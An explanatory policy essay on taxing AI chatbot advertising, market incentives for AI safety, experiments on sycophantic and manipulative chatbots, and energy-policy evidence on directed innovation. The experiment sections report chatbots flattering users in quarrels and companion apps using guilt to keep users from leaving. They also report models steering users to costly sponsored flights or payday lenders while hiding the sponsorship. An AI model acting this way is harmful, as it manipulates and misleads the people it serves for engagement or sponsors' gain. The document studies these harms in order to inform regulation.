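A cap on advertising can be better for consumers than either a ban or no limit. In a harsher example, where a full load of ads destroys 90 per cent of the service's usefulness, consumer surplus (what the service is worth to users minus what they pay) is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a ban and 0.049 when ads are capped at 78 per cent of the maximum. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the platform to offer premium customers a better deal, and it leaves enough advertising revenue to pay for quality. This result depends on the values assumed. In the table's example, tightening the limit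 slightly from the maximum would lower consumer surplus, because some users would lose the service that ads had been paying for.

So advertising hurts every user in the first model, whereas in the second it helps many of those who would otherwise get little or nothing. The results differ mainly because only the first model includes naive users. Ji and colleagues assume that everyone knows how much ads will degrade the service, and their model ignores what people buy after seeing ads. If some users were naive, a person who gained access to a useful chatbot could lose more through bad purchases than the chatbot was worth. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that everyone values the platform's content equally, so a subscription fee excludes nobody and advertising cannot widen access.

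Research by Tang and colleagues (2025), which Ji and colleagues cite, gives some support for including naive users in the model. It found that people can fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot discloses them. Ji and colleagues' assumption about what happens without ads looks too pessimistic. ChatGPT had a useful free tier before it carried advertising, and Claude still has a free tier without ads. Companies may offer free tiers to attract future subscribers or to keep up with rivals, and the model includes neither motive. But it's less clear that they would serve a billion free users indefinitely without another source of income.

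### A 50 per cent tax on digital advertising

In spring 2024, Acemoglu and Johnson's *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* proposed a flat 50 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue. It would start once a company's annual digital advertising revenue passed $500 million, and would at first cover only revenue earned in the United States. The tax would apply to revenue rather than profit because multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries. Subscription income would be exempt, to push companies toward subscriptions and away from a business that depends on holding people's attention.

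Under the proposal, a company with $1 billion a year of US digital advertising revenue would pay no tax on the first $500 million and 50 per cent on the rest. It would owe $250 million, an average rate of 25 per cent. The proposal's wording suggests, but doesn't state outright, that the first $500 million stays exempt once a company passes the threshold. If the tax instead applied to all of the revenue, the company would owe $500 million, and a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would lose about half its advertising revenue.

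An earlier plan by the economist Paul Romer would charge this company nothing, because the charge starts at $5 billion. The rate then rises in steps, since Romer wanted to shrink the largest platforms. Acemoglu and Johnson set a lower threshold because they think smaller companies can do the same kind of damage.

In the same example, the tax would reduce the number of extra subscribers a company needs to replace its advertising revenue by a quarter, which may or may not be enough to make it switch. At ChatGPT Go's price of $96 a year, and ignoring the cost of serving them, the company would need 10.4 million extra subscribers to replace $1 billion of untaxed advertising revenue, and 7.8 million to replace the $750 million it keeps after the tax. The 50 per cent rate doesn't come from the 2025 model, so nobody knows whether it is high enough for that model to predict an improvement.

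The tax looks less favourable in the second model. A 50 per cent tax with no exemption would halve what the platform keeps from each ad. In the table's example, the share of users with no useful service would rise from 25 to 37.5 per cent, and the share with ad-free service from 15 to 28 per cent. Total consumer surplus would hardly change. If this model is closer to the truth, the tax mostly moves benefits from people who pay little for AI to people who pay a lot.

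### Subscriptions reward retention too

A company that sells subscriptions to an ad-free companion chatbot would owe nothing under this tax, however large it grew. Yet it also has a reason to keep people attached. If customers pay $8 a month and 10 per cent of them cancel each month, the average customer stays for ten months and pays $80. If the company cuts cancellations to 5 per cent, the average customer pays $160, whatever their reason for staying.

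There is a good argument that subscriptions are still the safer model. The considered self decides whether to pay, so a product that wastes its users' time should be hard to sell. In the earlier example, someone who foresaw the long, worthless sessions would pay nothing for them. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly predict their own overuse. A lonely teenager may not, and an automatically renewing subscription continues until someone cancels it. According to the theory of directed technical change, the tax would also make subscription-funded companions relatively more attractive to develop, because it would make advertising less profitable.

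A tax on use could reach these products. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the amount an AI provider bills for tokens. The country where people used the AI would collect the tax, and cloud computing companies would check the token counts. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. A companion app with a flat monthly fee doesn't bill its users by the token, so officials would need to estimate their token use.

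The proposed token tax is meant to replace tax revenue lost to automation, and it is poorly suited to reducing engagement. If a subscriber to an AI companion pays $8 a month and uses $2 worth of tokens, a 10 per cent tax adds 20 cents, which is a weak reason to redesign the product. A personal AI agent that uses $100 worth of tokens while working in the background would generate $10 of tax without taking any of its user's attention. The tax also falls equally on helpful and harmful conversations of the same length, and the amount due on any given conversation shrinks as tokens become cheaper.

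Other proposals to tax AI have different aims. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and a tax on data centres' electricity use that Virginia lawmakers approved. A company could pay either tax without changing how its chatbot treats people. But Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can also fund the auditors and technical experts whom regulators lack, so the revenue could help enforce rules that address chatbot behaviour directly.

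### Who pays for safety

Neither an advertising tax nor a token tax rewards a company for making its AI safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much safety the market provides without such a reward. In his model, one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider isn't directly affected. The provider and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while training by one agency helps only that agency.

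The provider recovers its investment in safety training through the fee it negotiates with each business, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is flat, and doubling the effect of the provider's safety training takes four times as much data. If the businesses also do some training of their own, the provider invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately.

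Competition pushes the businesses the other way, because accidents raise a firm's costs and a firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. With four firms selling fairly similar products, the formulas can give 41 per cent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. This is still about 6 per cent below the best level once consumers' gains from cheaper products are counted, and that level leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Very strong competition isn't always better, because it also reduces profits, and so reduces what a firm can earn by investing in safety.

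The provider's underinvestment doesn't make the finished products less safe as long as its business customers make up the difference with their own training. But each business pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. A company that sells its chatbot directly to the public has no business customers to make up the difference.

Tsoy considers two kinds of minimum standard:

- A standard for the finished product has no effect if firms already meet it. A higher standard makes them invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before.
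- A standard for the provider's model can make the provider invest more, but the businesses then cut back their own training. The finished product becomes safer only if the standard is higher than the level they would have reached anyway.

Neither standard reduces safety in the model, although an overly strict one can make businesses give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, a weak standard could lower safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to his more detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. His model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

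The model covers only accidents that cost a business money. If flattery keeps people subscribed to a companion app, the app's maker has no reason to pay to remove it, and competition could lead app makers to ask the provider for more of it. These incentives would work against flattery only if a minimum standard defined it as a fault.

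## Experiments on AI built to please and retain its users

A safety standard can treat flattery as a fault only if there is evidence that it does harm. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ mainly in how readily they agree, so later differences between the groups should come from the chatbots. Most of these trials measure people's answers within minutes of a single conversation. The few that last for weeks find small effects, and some trials find benefits.

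### Flattering advice

The main evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

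Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read one reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table gives the difference in points between the sycophantic and critical versions.

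| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

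People nevertheless preferred the flattering version. In the live chat they trusted it more, thought its answers were better, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. In the imagined quarrels, they preferred the worse advice, at least by the forum's standards. It's harder to tell in the live chat because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, and some of the people who came away more convinced may have been right.

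The size of the result also depends on the comparison. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The live trial therefore compares a chatbot that always takes the user's side with one that never does. It had no neutral group, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

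Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But part of the effect in the earlier trials may have come from the critical chatbot changing people's minds. If so, a policy that only made chatbots neutral would achieve less than those trials suggest.

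### How strongly users prefer flattery

A company's incentive to build a flattering product depends on how much users like it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most objective.

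The preference for agreeable answers looks weaker in the data companies use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three datasets in which people picked the better of several answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote between two models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent, and the rest were ties. The gap was about 11 percentage points in a second dataset and 1.5 in a third. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

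When users made an invalid moral claim, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23 points. In the third dataset, from annotators in five countries, the gap was slightly negative. A company can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by changing who it asks and what it asks them to judge, which probably costs less than losing users.

Memory, by contrast, seems to increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. In 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly worsens sycophancy. These tests make such an effect more plausible, although they used prepared profiles rather than ChatGPT's own memory.

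### Effects over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Three groups discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The group with the sycophantic chatbot ended up nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Its members rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

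That difference is 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers ordinarily vary), which researchers usually call small. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, not one of the trial's main tests, so another team should repeat the finding before a government relies on it. People who used the sycophantic chatbots did not spend less time with other people, and they felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. However, the trial's chatbots forgot each conversation, so it may understate the effect of commercial AI companions, many of which remember past conversations.

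*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text on both measures, though the advantage shrank among heavy users.

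Heavy users were also lonelier and socialised less. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation. Participants decided how long to chat each day, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. And because everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than using no chatbot.

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They followed people for a week at most, so the evidence for this benefit is short-term, as it is for most of the measured harms. A ban on companion chatbots would remove this benefit to prevent a long-term harm that experiments have not yet established.

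### Warmth and accuracy

Making a chatbot sound warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 3,667 pairs of messages between people and chatbots for *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task.

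The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. Sad users are presumably among the people a warm chatbot is meant to help. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a regulator who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

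Training two of the models on the same conversations to sound cold caused little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so the warmth itself seems to be responsible. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth without also rewarding accuracy. Their experiment shows what happens when a company pursues one goal carelessly, not that a warm chatbot has to be inaccurate. It also had no human participants, so it measured wrong answers but not how people responded to them.

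### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a role-played attempt to hold them back. These tactics have little purpose except engagement. One app, designed for well-being, never used them, so developers can choose to build a companion app without them.

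In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a plain farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The extra minutes are an example of the overrun in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Participants who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app and criticise it to others, which might discourage some companies from using these tactics even without a law. The practice is also one of the easier ones to ban, because the user has already said they want to go. A regulator can send an app a few hundred goodbyes and read the replies, without having to decide how much chatting is too much.

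### What people use and what they want

The larger body of evidence on this gap comes from social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users, paid some to cut their social media use and let others set daily limits for themselves. People who could set limits used the apps about 16 per cent less, without being paid to. From these responses, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that is right, a tax on every minute would fall mostly on use that self-control problems don't cause.

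*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm, which predicted engagement, showed users more political posts expressing anger and more hostility toward the other political side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but users may also have seen fewer posts from people they disagreed with.

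Both studies support the idea that engagement is a poor measure of what people want. Neither gives a number that a government could apply to chatbots, because a social network selects posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes each reply for one user, and many people use it to finish a task.

### Advertisers' interests against users' interests

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., April 2026) tested how 23 models behave when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time.

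In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The last two columns below cover replies in which the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The ranges reflect richer and poorer users, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably than the user's choice | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
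|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to push the sponsored flight and the most likely to omit that it was sponsored. A regulator who tested only disclosure would rank the models in nearly the reverse order of one who tested how often they pushed the sponsored flight.

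The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent on average) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). But in another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short loans. Every model in that test promoted them in at least 60 per cent of replies, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in at most 1 per cent.

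*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time and promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies. In the flight test, asking first for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight cut sponsored recommendations to 1 per cent. Few users are likely to know to do this, and someone desperate for a loan may not think to compare lenders.

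These experiments put the sponsor's wishes directly into the model's instructions, and no real customer bought a ticket or took out a loan. OpenAI has promised to keep ChatGPT's ads separate from its answers, so the experiments don't show that the ads distort those answers. They do show that most of these models won't reliably protect the user if a company breaks such a promise or never makes one. A rule could forbid companies to put sponsors' wishes in a model's instructions, but inspectors would need access to those instructions to enforce it.

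### What a tax or prize could measure

A tax on sycophancy or a prize for reducing it needs a score that rises with the harm and falls only when the product improves. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found a serious problem with some existing scores, which count features such as validating the user's feelings, being indirect and sounding positive. The researchers took comments telling a Reddit poster that they were in the wrong, and had an AI rewrite them to acknowledge the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as substantially more sycophantic.

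Two hundred people who compared pairs of comments also thought the rewriting improved them. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen. A tax based on these scores would charge a company when its chatbot tactfully tells people they are wrong, and a prize could reward a chatbot just for being rude. Cheng and colleagues' main measure avoids much of this problem because it records whether a reply endorses what the user did, regardless of tone.

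A better criterion would judge the verdict separately from the manner:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues first classify whether the user's claim deserves agreement, then check whether the model challenged it. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples.
- Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, give a model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. A model that clears both narrators is flattering at least one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

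The second test would suit a prize, because improvement is possible but far from complete. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained models to prefer replies that everyone affected by a quarrel could accept. This cut the rate at which the models cleared both narrators of blame from 62.9 to 26.6 per cent. It also cut endorsement of statements of intent to cause harm from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent. The prize would also have to penalise models that blame both narrators, because otherwise a chatbot that blamed everyone would win. The judges would need to keep their test cases secret, since companies could otherwise train on them.

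Even a good criterion can produce different results depending on who applies it. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 1,000 flight recommendations. The first classified 47 per cent as sponsored, the second 65 per cent and the third 71 per cent. If a rule allowed no more than half to be sponsored, the recommendations would pass under the first model and fail under the other two. A tax proportional to the sponsored share would be about 50 per cent higher under the third model than under the first. The law would have to specify which model and version to use, and somebody would have to check that model's judgements against people's own.

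Companies' A/B tests don't solve this either. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel agents, points out that a booking looks the same in the results whether the agent found the traveller a better match or steered them toward an option that pays a higher commission. The tests show the company whether a new version sells more, but a regulator who asked for the results would not learn why.

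### Warning labels

A disclosure rule doesn't require putting a price on the harm, but it works only if people act on the information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to the same sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or both that it might do so and that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

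The plain AI label had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against laws that require one, because participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, and such laws also protect people who don't. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit remains possible. For the strongest warning, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in how right people felt runs from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02, so it does not rule out a fall of 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth finding.

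A warning probably does little for someone who is already talking to the chatbot. It could still influence what companies build, because the stronger warnings also reduced people's stated likelihood of returning, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. If a law required the warning only on chatbots that failed a sycophancy test, companies could keep more users by passing it. That incentive would disappear if every chatbot had to carry the same banner. The effect on returning may also fade, since people may stop noticing a banner they see every day.

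## Energy prices, carbon policy and the direction of invention

Trials on chatbots can show how a product affects people, but not whether a tax or subsidy would lead companies to develop a different one. The longest statistical record on that question comes from energy, where fuel prices have risen and fallen for decades, governments have taxed carbon and subsidised alternatives, and inventors have documented their work in patents.

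### Counting inventions with patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in return for publishing how it works. Patent offices file each patent under a detailed technical code, so economists can count solar patents separately from coal patents. The US system has more than 300 main classes and 50,000 subclasses (Popp 1999, a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*). Economists can rarely separate research budgets this way, because companies seldom break them down by technology and many don't publish them. Inventors usually apply early in a project, so the application date also shows roughly when the research happened.

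Patents are an incomplete measure of invention, however. Most have little commercial value, and a patent doesn't show that anyone used the invention. Companies patent new products more readily than new ways of making them, and in some industries they prefer secrecy. Inventors' tendency to patent also changes over time. Successful patent applications by Americans fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then rose to 59,032 by 1990. A field with 550 patents in 1971 and 400 in 1985 would seem to be shrinking, although its share of all patents had grown from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. Popp therefore measures energy patents as a share of the total.

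Researchers also have to decide which patents belong to a field. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp, 2019) describes a test by Bruns and Kalthaus, who used the search methods of 51 papers to produce 306 counts of solar patents. The largest count was 243 times the smallest. When they repeated two earlier studies with these counts, the effect of policy on patenting kept the same direction but varied in size. The direction of an effect in this literature is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

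Even a correct count of inventions doesn't show how companies use them. Between 1980 and 2004, the average fuel economy of new American cars rose by less than 6.5 per cent, while their horsepower rose by 80 per cent. Knittel, whose work Popp reviews, estimated that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 per cent if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. Engineers had made engines much more efficient, but carmakers used most of the gain to sell faster, heavier cars.

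### How quickly research follows energy prices

The oil crises of the 1970s were an early test of whether prices redirect research. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge strongly affected energy-saving invention. Summarising the results in *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) reported a long-run elasticity of energy patents with respect to energy prices of 0.354 across 11 technologies. This means that a 10 per cent rise in prices eventually leads to about 3.5 per cent more energy patents as a share of the total, and a doubling of prices to about 28 per cent more.

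In Popp's model, inventors form their expectations from past prices, and each year's price counts for 0.829 times as much as the following year's. If prices rise once and stay high, this gives

**share of the full response after n years = 1 − 0.829ⁿ**

That works out at 17 per cent in the first year, 61 per cent within five years and 85 per cent within ten. Some fields moved much faster. Americans applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

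Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of these technologies had already peaked in the late 1970s. Popp argues that the easier discoveries had run out. Later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents, which suggests that those patents gave them less to build on. If so, a constant tax would affect research most in its early years, and a government that wanted to keep research at the same level would have to keep raising the tax.

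Popp controls for federal spending on energy research, but a study of one country can't fully separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed in the 1970s. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar effect in industries across 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions.

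### Clean and dirty cars

A stronger test compares companies that face different prices at the same time. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did this for 3,412 companies and individuals with car patents between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

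Oil costs much the same everywhere, but fuel taxes vary by country. A carmaker that sells mainly in the United States should therefore respond more to an American tax rise than one that sells mainly in Japan. Aghion and colleagues calculated a fuel price for each firm by weighting each country's price according to where the firm had taken out patents before 1986, because companies tend to patent where they expect to sell. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would count twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

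The table shows the elasticities they found.

| A 1 per cent increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +0.97% | −0.57% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +0.31% | About 0 |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +0.14% | +0.56% |
| Other firms' clean patents, where its inventors work | +0.27% | −0.09% |
| Other firms' dirty patents, where its inventors work | −0.17% | +0.15% |

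A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices is associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 17 per cent.

A firm's research history also matters. Compared with an otherwise similar firm, one with twice the stock of past dirty patents files about 47 per cent more new dirty patents but only 10 per cent more clean ones. In Acemoglu's energy calculation, which used these data, this path dependence was too weak to lock research into one technology. Popp points out that experienced firms may simply be better at all kinds of research.

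Path dependence can also strengthen a policy once it starts to work. Aghion and colleagues simulated a permanent 40 per cent rise in worldwide fuel prices from 2005 levels. The stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock in 2020, compared with well after 2030 without the price rise. When they held past knowledge fixed at its 2005 level, so that new inventions didn't help later ones, the same price rise had a much smaller effect.

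The result for clean patents is less secure than its fame suggests. Aghion and colleagues also tested fuel taxes alone, which governments control more directly than fuel prices. A 10 per cent higher tax was associated with 4 per cent more clean patents in their preferred statistical model, but the effect was not significant in two other models. The fall in dirty patents appeared in all three. Higher electricity prices, which make electric cars less attractive, were associated with fewer clean patents, though this estimate was also imprecise. This supports the main result, because if general concern about the climate were driving both prices and research, higher electricity prices should have been associated with more clean patents.

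Public research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents. Most of the money went to fuel-efficient combustion engines, and the subsidies were associated with more patents for those engines, so a government programme labelled "clean transport" can lead to better petrol engines.

### The European carbon market

The European Union began limiting carbon emissions from power stations and factories in 2005. Companies covered by its carbon market need a permit for each tonne they emit and can trade these permits. Coverage depends on the characteristics of each plant, not the company that owns it, so the market can cover one company and not another similar one.

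In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) estimated that the EU carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among regulated firms, with no fall in their other patents. Because these firms file a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the total rose by only about 1 per cent.

Popp's review gives different figures, with increases of 36.2 per cent among regulated firms and 0.38 per cent across the EU. These cover only the 3,428 of 5,568 regulated firms that the researchers matched with a similar unregulated firm. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the largest firms, which file many of the patents, had no close match. The effect on European research was small on either set of figures. Permits were cheap for much of the period and cost almost nothing for part of 2007, so the study provides little evidence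 of what a high carbon price would do.

The comparison may also miss inventions by companies outside the market. A power company that has to cut emissions often buys equipment from a supplier that does the research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no increase in patenting beyond the regulated firms. But Miller, in a 2014 working paper that Popp discusses, estimated that counting only regulated firms misses 71 per cent of the invention the market caused. If unregulated firms also responded, they were a poor comparison group and the true effect was larger.

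Noailly and Smeets studied more than 5,000 European companies and found that the shift toward renewable energy came mostly from specialist renewable firms entering and specialist fossil-fuel firms leaving. Companies that worked on both still focused mainly on fossil fuels.

### What a rule rewards

Some rules encourage companies to do only what the law requires. Before 1990, most new US coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody earned anything by exceeding 90 per cent. The 1990 Clean Air Act introduced tradable permits, which let plants earn money from each extra tonne they removed. Scrubber patents became less common, so the policy would have looked like a failure if judged by their number, but the new ones improved removal.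 In 1995, the first year of trading, plants installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent.

Prices don't always encourage invention better than rules do. Noailly found that stricter building codes led to more invention in home energy efficiency in Europe, while energy prices had no significant effect overall. Prices did affect invention in boilers and lighting, which people choose for themselves, but not in insulation, probably because a builder installs it and somebody else pays the heating bill.

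### A small grant and a large one

Higher energy prices help an inventor only if she can afford to build her invention. Research also benefits people who don't pay for it, so companies do too little of it. Popp estimated that the median energy patent saved the industries using it $14.5 million in the long run, while those industries spent $2.25 million on research per patent. Both problems are reasons to subsidise research, but the effect of grants is hard to measure because the firms that win them are usually the more promising ones.

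In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were presumably much alike, so later differences between them should come from the grant.

The first grant, of about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. It also increased patenting and the chance of earning revenue. Winners could then compete for a second grant of about $1 million, which had no detectable effect on venture capital and at most a small one on patents. Howell argues that the first grant helped by paying for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked. By the second stage, many of the best companies had already found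 private money and didn't apply.

The comparison shows that small grants help energy companies survive and grow, but not that grants draw researchers away from other work, because all the applicants were already working on energy. For AI, the result favours many small awards for working demonstrations, such as a tutoring chatbot with no engagement target, over a few large awards to companies that could have raised the money anyway.

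### How solar panels became cheap

Solar power received all these kinds of support, at different times and mostly in different countries. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States funded research and bought early panels. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years, and several other countries adopted similar subsidies. Chinese companies then built large factories to supply this demand, with cheap loans, land and tax breaks from the state. By 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at each main stage of panel manufacturing.

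Adjusted for inflation, solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, $5 in 2000, $2 in 2010 and less than 40 cents in 2019. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to explain the fall in a 2018 study covering 1980 to 2012. They calculated how much each improvement, such as more efficient cells or larger factories, had saved, then assigned the savings to broader causes. Research by governments and companies contributed most over the whole period, but after 2001 economies of scale became almost as important. They attributed about 60 per cent of the total fall to policies that enlarged the market, because a larger market encouraged companies to do research and build bigger factories. The accounting is careful, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Germany's solar subsidies.

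Gerarden came closer to answering that question by modelling how solar panel makers respond to demand. Popp reports that in Gerarden's simulations, the estimated benefits of German subsidies were at least 22 per cent higher when the innovation they encouraged was included. Some of those benefits last after the subsidies end, because future panels stay cheaper.

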